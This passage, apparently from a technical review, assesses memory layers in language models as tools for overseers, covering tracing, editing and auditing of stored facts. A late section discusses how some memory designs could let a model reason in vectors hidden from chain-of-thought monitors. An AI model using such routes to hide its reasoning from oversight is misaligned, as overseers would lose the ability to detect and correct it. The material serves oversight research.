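The gate also controls how much the memory contributes to the output. When the model processed a Wikipedia article about Sakana AI, the gate in the upper memory layer opened mainly at unfamiliar names, such as "David Ha", while the gate in the lower layer stayed open for almost every token. In models whose ordinary attention layers covered the whole text, the gates stayed close to zero. These models had learned not to rely on the memory, as had some differentiable neural computers. Zhao and Jones made such models use the memory more by restricting ordinary attention to the latest 512 tokens during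 most of training. Franke and colleagues had used dropout for the same purpose in 2018.

In another test, they stopped the slots from changing. The model became clearly worse at predicting long documents, but the effect was smaller for short educational texts. So what the model had written to memory mattered for the long documents. But this tests the memory as a whole and can't show whether the slots in the display caused the answer. When the model read texts from six fields one after another, it improved on each field but often lost the improvement while reading the next.

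### Feed-forward memory with one entry per token

A product-key layer computes its query from a vector that may reflect the whole text so far, so nobody can tell from a word alone which slots the model will read. Several designs from 2026 use the text itself as the address. In *MemoryLLM*, researchers at Apple do this by changing what the feed-forward networks receive. Normally, the input includes what the attention layers have gathered from other words. In their design, it is only the embedding e(j) of the current token:

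h_new(j) = h(j) + attention(h)(j) + FFN(e(j))

In this design, the feed-forward network (FFN) adds the same vector for "bank" whether the sentence is about rivers or money, and attention has to determine which meaning applies. Because the network's output depends only on the token and the vocabulary is finite, one can compute the output for every token in advance and store the results in a table. The researchers wanted this for efficiency as well as interpretability, since the table can be kept outside the processor's scarce memory.

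The change makes a model of a given size less accurate. The table compares models the researchers trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Total parameters (millions) | Parameters outside the lookup table (millions) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 737 | 737 | 19.7 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 | 402 | 20.9 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 | 245 | 22.1 |
| Ordinary transformer | 265 | 265 | 23.2 |

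A hybrid version returns three eighths of the feed-forward parameters to a component that takes the context as input. With about 1.2 billion parameters in total, it performed almost as well as an ordinary transformer.

To study the contents, the researchers calculated how strongly each token activates each key in the first layer and grouped tokens with similar patterns. The groups included punctuation marks, personal names and places. The researchers also report clear groups in the other layers. These groups are less informative than they seem, because the layer's input is an embedding and similar words already have similar embeddings. Even a layer with random weights would probably group many of the same words.

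They also gradually reduced the contribution of the feed-forward networks to see which tasks depend on them. At half strength, accuracy fell by 70 percent on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by 39 percent on a set of easy science questions. It fell by 1 to 11 percent on four tests that they class as reasoning. They conclude that the networks matter more for recalling knowledge than for reasoning. But on Winogrande, one of the reasoning tests, the full model scored only 52 percent, and guessing between the two answers would score about 50 percent, so accuracy had little room to fall. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall, since its designers chose passages whose last word depends on the wider context.

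The researchers suggest that people could edit knowledge or suppress toxic language by changing particular keys, but they didn't try it. *STEM* (2026) makes a similar proposal for a related design, which replaces only one of the tables in a feed-forward network with entries looked up by token. The rest of the network can still respond to context. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 3 or 4 percent in models with up to a billion parameters, so an address fixed by the token doesn't have to make a model worse.

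### Engram's short word sequences

A name such as "Alexander the Great" spans several tokens, so a single token is a poor key for looking up facts about him. Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University present in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens at every position. It first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple". Even so, there are almost a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, too many for each to have its own entry. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn each sequence into row numbers in a table. Different sequences can land on the same row, so the model uses eight hash functions for each sequence length and joins the rows they find. Two sequences that share one row will seldom share all eight.

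Because the rows depend only on the text, they can't reflect its wider meaning. A gate α corrects for this by comparing the retrieved vector with the model's current state h:

α = σ( h·k / √d )

output = α·v

Here k and v are a key and a value that the model computes from the retrieved rows, and d is the dimension of the vectors. The model rescales h and k before computing the score, and σ turns the score into a number between zero and one. If the retrieved content doesn't fit the context, α should be close to zero.

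The DeepSeek team compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters and the same amount of computation per token. One was a mixture-of-experts model. The other had fewer experts and used the freed parameters for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram memory.

| Test | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
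| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The memory helped more with reasoning than with factual questions, which suggests that it is not mainly a store of facts. The researchers think that an ordinary model uses its first layers to assemble names and set phrases from their parts, and that the lookup replaces this step. In support, they found that the internal vectors in the fifth layer of the Engram model were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the other model.

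They also switched off the memory in the trained model. It kept 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA and 29 to 44 percent across factual tests, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. The result shows that factual answers depend on the memory, but the facts themselves could be stored elsewhere. If the model relies on the memory to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales", switching it off may stop the model from retrieving facts about her stored in other layers. The model trained without Engram scored nearly as well on TriviaQA as the intact Engram model, so the other layers can evidently store such facts. The researchers warn that a model trained with the memory may behave unpredictably without it.

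Their display of the gates shows high values at the ends of names and phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". The model computes eight gates for each token, but according to a footnote, not all of them had patterns that people could interpret. The display shows the ones that best matched meaningful phrases. It shows when the model used what it had looked up, but not what the rows contain.

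Other designs don't have readable addresses. *Lngram* (2026) forms its sequences from codes that the model computes from its internal vectors, so a person can't find the entry from the words alone.

### Editing facts through word sequences

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct a model's facts by changing only this kind of memory. They report that two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, use related designs. They ran their experiments on a third model, LongCat-Flash-Lite.

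An edit has to deal with the fact that the address is a wording and not a fact. "The employer of Alex" and "Alex works for" lead to different entries, and many unrelated sentences may share the entry for a common phrase. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes several paraphrases of the fact. For each paraphrase, the program lists the entries that the model reads at the last token of the subject's name.
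2. The program searches for a change b to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer for all the paraphrases.
3. It divides this change among the entries, with a larger penalty λ for changing entries that other texts are likely to use.

For a single wording that reads several entries, and with a memory that simply adds them up, the last step gives entry j the change

u(j) = b / ( λ(j) · (1 + Σ_i 1/λ(i)) )

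If a common two-word sequence has a penalty of 1 and a rare three-word sequence has a penalty of 0.1, the rare sequence receives 83 percent of the change and the common one 8 percent. The other 8 percent is not made. In practice, the program solves for all the facts and wordings in a batch at once, because they may share entries.

The table shows results after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts for testing such methods. The scores are percentages, and the first two columns show how often the model preferred the new fact.

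| Method | Wording used for the edit | New wordings | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit, which changes the experts' weights | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Training the entries for the subject's name directly | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Most of the improvement on new wordings came from the paraphrases. About 2 percent of the new wordings retrieved none of the changed entries, and these accounted for half of the failures. The edits also worked for questions that combine several facts if the model wrote out its reasoning first. When it did, it was almost three times as accurate as with the best competing method. Cai and colleagues suggest that the written steps contain the words that retrieve the changed entries.

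They then ran the kind of test that most earlier displays of memory reads lacked. In the edited model, they undid only the changes for the fact in question, and the model largely stopped giving the new answer. Undoing the same number of randomly chosen changes to other entries had no effect. This is strong evidence that the entries linked to a fact caused the model's answer, but only for facts that the researchers had just written into the memory. Undoing an edit restores the original entries, so the return of the old answer doesn't show whether the old fact was in the memory or in the rest of the network. The edits may have suppressed old facts without removing them, as edits made with ROME mostly had.

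The side effects were modest. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 percent of its average score on six general tests, though it became noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues think this happened because the two sentences can lead to different entries, only some of which had changed. More than 92 percent of the new errors on unrelated questions involved a changed entry. To judge how useful this is for finding side effects, we would also need to know how many correctly answered questions involved a changed entry.

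### Which properties the researchers tested

Researchers gave very unequal attention to the five properties of an inspectable memory. In this table, "by design" means the property follows from how the memory works, and "examples" means the researchers showed a few cases without measuring how typical those cases were.

| Design | Readable contents | Traceable reads | Faithful reads | Local edits | Complete store |
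|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory finetuning | Not considered | Measured | Measured for new facts, all trained slots together | Measured by average scores | Not considered |
| Memory added to Qwen | Not considered | Measured | Not considered | Measured by average scores | Not considered |
| Fast-weight product keys | Examples | Examples | Measured for the whole memory | Not considered | Not considered |
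| MemoryLLM | Measured for groups of tokens | By design | Measured for the whole memory | Asserted | Not considered |
| Engram | Examples of gates only | By design | Measured for the whole memory | Not considered | Asserted in part |
| Engram-style memory with edits | Not considered | By design | Measured for edited facts | Measured | Not considered |

Average scores are a coarse test of local edits. An 11 percent drop in F1 doesn't show which answers changed, and a score can stay the same because new correct answers offset new errors. In Engram, hashing can also assign different sequences to the same row, so an edit to one sequence can affect text that never mentions the subject.

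The DeepSeek team called Engram the primary store of the model's knowledge, but the model could still answer some factual questions with Engram switched off.

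## The case for and against memory layers as oversight tools

Anyone who oversees a language model, whether at the company that built it or at an outside agency, would want to learn three things from its memory: what the latest update added, which entries produced a given answer, and whether removing those entries stops the behavior. Suppose a company updates a customer-service model every week with new product information, and the model starts telling customers to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when combined. The overseer would want to know whether last week's update caused this, and to remove the advice without affecting anything else.

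The overseer needs readable contents to see what the update added, and traceable, faithful reads to find the entries behind the advice. Removing the advice for good requires that edits be local and that the memory be a complete store.

### Short logs and small updates

The first argument for memory layers is that there is little to search. In the model that Lin and colleagues built, each token reads at most 128 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers. The feed-forward network that the memory replaced used all of its about 50 million weights for every token. A log of the slots read and their attention weights would take less than a kilobyte per token, so a company could keep one for every answer its model gives.

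An update sometimes changes as few as 25 slots, and a developer who saves the old values can restore them exactly. Changing a slot's value can't affect the result for a text if the model never reads that slot while processing it. An overseer could therefore run a large collection of texts through the model and test only those for which it reads a changed slot, a shortcut that full finetuning and LoRA don't offer.

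How much work this saves depends on which slots change. If the model read a million slots equally often, it would have an 80 percent chance of reading at least one of 25 changed slots while processing a 500-token text. The shortcut is useful only if the update avoids slots that the model reads often when processing ordinary text, as sparse memory finetuning is designed to do.

The test in which Cai and colleagues undid their own edits also provides some direct evidence that changed entries can control an answer. No comparable test exists for the 2015 attention tables.

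### Unlabelled contents, idle slots and copies elsewhere

However, an overseer can't tell from a list of changed slots how the model's knowledge or behavior changed. Twenty-five new vectors could hold the name of a cat or a habit of giving dangerous advice. The text used for the update is a much better record of what it was meant to add. Inspecting slots is worthwhile mainly if it reveals effects that nobody would expect from reading that text, and no one has yet shown that it does.

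The intended use of memory layers makes them harder to inspect. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval-augmented generation is the natural way to give a model new facts today. They hope that memory layers will eventually store what a model learns from mistakes and feedback, for instance in programming, where the right document is hard to look up. Memory layers would then be most useful for content that is hardest to write down as a readable entry.

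A slot can also be part of a successful computation without its contents mattering. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, studied models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models generate a series of vectors between two marker tokens, and researchers had generally assumed that the vectors stored visual evidence. Guo and colleagues replaced them with zeros, random numbers or fixed vectors, and average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points. In one model, hiding the image cut accuracy from 84.5 to 22.8 percent, and supplying the vectors computed while the image was visible raised accuracy only to 27.6 percent. For most versions of two of the three methods tested, the markers alone preserved 78 to 100 percent of the benefit. These vectors are not slots in a memory layer, so the result doesn't show that memory layers work this way, but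 it does show that a plausible account of what a model stores can be wrong, and that changing the stored contents can reveal the error.

The most serious objection is that the rest of the model may hold the same knowledge. Lin and colleagues replaced one feed-forward network out of 22, and the other 21 trained on the same text, as did all the attention layers. Research on memorization gives little reason to think that knowledge would keep to one place:

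- *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that stopped models from reciting memorized text by changing selected parameters. Most of these parameters were in attention layers. Much of the training signal for memorization had gone into the input embeddings, yet changing those had little effect, so the place where training makes its changes need not be the place that matters for recall.
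- *Reason to Rote* (2025) tested whether a model stores memorized labels as a look-up table. Disabling important attention heads damaged the model's reasoning more than its recall of the labels, which suggests that the labels were spread over many signals.
- *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, discusses a study in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing regions picked for their link to the knowledge.

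Given the last result, deleting a few slots may make an answer disappear even if the knowledge was never stored in them.

### How far the older systems are a precedent

One could argue from history that memory layers will disappoint as oversight tools. Researchers published persuasive displays of what earlier networks read from memory but seldom tested those displays. They later found that some networks bypassed their memory or spread their attention almost evenly. Memory layers use the same basic operation, so their logs will probably mislead people too.

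The historical premise is mostly sound, though researchers also used the same displays to find and repair real faults. The comparison with today's systems is weaker, because they differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter for inspection.

| Difference | Older systems | Memory layers | Effect on the case for memory layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fills a slot | Often text that people could read | Vectors set by training | Weakens it |
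| Slots in one read | Usually all of them | A few dozen per head, and none of the rest | Strengthens it |
| How long contents last | Usually one story or sequence | Usually until the next update | Strengthens it, since evidence about a slot can accumulate |
| Other places for the knowledge | Few, when stories were random | Every other layer | Weakens it |
| Size | At most 512 slots in DeepMind's displays | Often a million or more | Weakens it for human readers, less so for software |
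| Tasks | Copying, sorting, short stories | Any text | Weakens it, since nobody knows the right procedure in advance |
| Tests | Few changed what a slot held | Researchers can change slots and undo the changes | Strengthens it |

Sparse reads remove much of the problem with flat attention, but they don't address bypassing, which has already recurred in some of the models in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*.

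The precedent is a good reason to reject a display of memory slots as evidence on its own. But the older displays mostly went untested, so they give little reason to expect every test of memory layers to fail. Evidence from other kinds of model helps make up for the missing tests.

### Concept units that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models are a useful comparison because people decide in advance what their units mean. The model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the species from the concept scores alone. A person can read and correct the scores.

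Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that the scores can carry a lot of unrelated information. They trained one network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no", which should not have helped. The second network was still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, because the scores were probabilities that varied with the digit's shape and so carried some information about whether it was odd or even.

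In another experiment, the network had to judge whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but it had concept units for only two of them. When exactly one of those two is positive, the answer depends on the third, so someone who knows only the true signs of the two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The network reached 0.999 because training had encoded information about the third number in the two units.

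Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition of one type:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's representation of it, Y is the final answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The representation leaks if it reveals more about the answer than the concept does. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), restricting the scores to zero and one reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

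Memory slots are less closely tied to a meaning than concept units are. Training pushes a concept unit towards its label, whereas people label a memory slot only afterwards, based on which texts cause the model to read it. A slot that responds to texts about television may also hold a lot of other information in its 1,024 numbers. Deleting the slot to remove information about television would delete whatever else it holds.

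Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating all leakage as harmful. Any practical list of concepts is incomplete, and a network limited to that list will often be less accurate. On this view, some leakage is acceptable if the network still responds properly when a person corrects a concept. That standard is sensible for a doctor who wants to correct a diagnosis, but too weak for an overseer who wants to rule out hidden contents, because a network could respond properly to every correction and still carry information that nobody thought to look for.

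A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on how much their concepts leaked about the final answer. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, because it predicts its answer from the image and not from its concepts. A memory could likewise score low because the model ignores it.

### Models trained to keep facts out of their weights

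To reduce duplication, limited memory language models are trained not to learn facts that an external store supplies. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced the design in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). Their software marked specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth, in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia and stored them as 54.6 million readable triples. In the training text, a database query comes before each marked fact. The model learns to write the query and to continue the text after the fact, but the loss excludes the fact itself, so training does little to make the model memorize it. When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

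*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written query with a vector taken from the model's internal state. The stored values are still passages of text, each linked to its source document. A person can still read what the model retrieved, but can no longer read the query.

Both groups also tested their models with retrieval switched off. The table shows scores out of 100 for Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model and for the 360-million-parameter model that Feldman and colleagues trained on web text. The ordinary models were the same size and trained on the same text, but had no store. In T-REx, the model fills in a missing word in a factual statement. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports.

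| Study | Test | Ordinary model | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Feldman and colleagues | FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues | T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Feldman and colleagues | TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Feldman and colleagues | PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
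| Feldman and colleagues | SimpleQA | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |

The store supplies many of the answers, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. Any fact that the marking software misses enters the weights as usual. Some of the score that remains without the store must also come from guessing. One T-REx statement describes a man born in 1968 as "an Indian" followed by a blank, and a model can guess "actor" without knowing anything about him. On PopQA, the model without its store did almost as well as the ordinary model. Either it had learned nearly as many of these facts or both models were mostly guessing, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

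Deletion worked well in a controlled test. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions about 200 fictional authors, whom no model can know from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5 percent of the material. The model's answers were then statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never seen the deleted facts, and its other abilities did not suffer. Facts about real people are harder to delete, since the same fact may also appear in unmarked text.

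Feldman and colleagues describe trained memory layers as "not directly inspectable or editable". This is slightly overstated, because programs can now edit them, but nobody can open a slot and correct a word. For facts, a model trained to depend on a store of text is more useful to an overseer than a memory layer. However, the models trained this way are small, and their stores only hold content that fits in short passages of text, which excludes the skills that Lin and colleagues have in mind.

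### Memory and readable reasoning

Facts are only part of what an overseer cares about. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of planned misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains why such monitoring is possible and how changes in architecture could end it.

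Their argument rests on the fact that, for each token, information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which people can usually understand. An architecture that reasons in vectors instead might not need to write down any of its reasoning.

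Whether a memory weakens this safeguard depends on how the model writes to it. An ordinary memory layer is fixed while the model runs, so it gives late results no new route back to earlier layers. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, each layer reads back only what that same layer has stored, and late results can still reach earlier layers only through text. A neural Turing machine has such a route, because its controller can store the result of one step and use it as input for the next. If designers added that kind of memory to a language model, the model could carry out long calculations in vectors that no monitor can read, and the trace of its memory reads would be a poor substitute for the lost text.

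Korbak and colleagues recommend testing whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its answer, and they warn that monitoring can create a false sense of safety. Both points apply to memory logs. They also worry that training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could make that reasoning less faithful. Similarly, rewarding a model for having a clean memory might move the unwanted content into other layers.

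*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes routinely scoring written reasoning for its legibility and its coverage of what the answer requires. Memory layers have no standard equivalent, though auditing individual facts would be a first step toward one.

### Auditing one fact

The following audit, including the dam and all the numbers, is hypothetical. An overseer wants to know whether a model's memory layer stores the fact that the Larkfield Dam opened in 1962, and whether clearing some slots would remove it.

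1. Ask for the year in 100 wordings that name the dam, and record which slots the model reads. Keep the slots that come up every time but rarely in ordinary text. Suppose there are 200.
2. Set the values of these slots to zero and leave their keys alone. The model then gives them the same attention weights as before but gets nothing back. Removing the slots altogether would shift their weight to others and change more than intended.
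3. Ask the original question again, followed by 100 new wordings and 1,000 questions about unrelated facts.
4. Restore the 200 slots, clear 200 others that the model reads for the same question, and ask it again. If the answer disappears this time too, the loss isn't specific to the chosen slots.
5. Clear the chosen slots again and try to recover the year from the rest of the model. Ask when "the dam that flooded the village of Ashby Vale" opened. Then briefly train the other layers on the dam's height and river, but never on its year, and repeat the original question.

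The table shows the percentage of correct answers two imaginary models give when asked one question repeatedly. A similar model that had never seen the fact would guess the right year 3 percent of the time.

| Test (invented numbers) | Both models before clearing | Pass | Misleading pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| New wordings that name the dam | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| Unrelated facts | 72 | 72 | 71 |
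| Original question, 200 other slots cleared | 98 | 94 | 93 |
| Dam described but not named | 88 | 4 | 79 |
| Original question after training on other facts about the dam | 98 | 3 | 91 |

An overseer who stopped after the fourth row would reach the same verdict on both models. In the misleading case, the slots held what the model needed to recognize the name "Larkfield Dam", while other layers held the year. After the slots were cleared, the model could no longer retrieve the year from the name, but it could from a description of the dam. Training it on the dam's height and river let it retrieve the year from the name again.

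Guo and colleagues point out that zeros are unlike the values a model normally receives, so an answer might disappear because the model malfunctions. They therefore also swapped in real contents from other examples. The overseer could do the same by copying in the values that the model reads for another dam and seeing whether it gives that dam's year. This would rule out a simple malfunction, but both imaginary models could pass. The swap could change the answer by changing a stored year, or by changing the name that the model recognizes and uses to look up the year elsewhere.

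Even a genuine pass covers only one fact and the recovery methods the overseer tried. If 100 randomly chosen facts all passed, the true share of recoverable facts could still be about 3 percent. The dangerous cleaning advice would be harder to audit than the dam, because the overseer may not know which questions bring it out.
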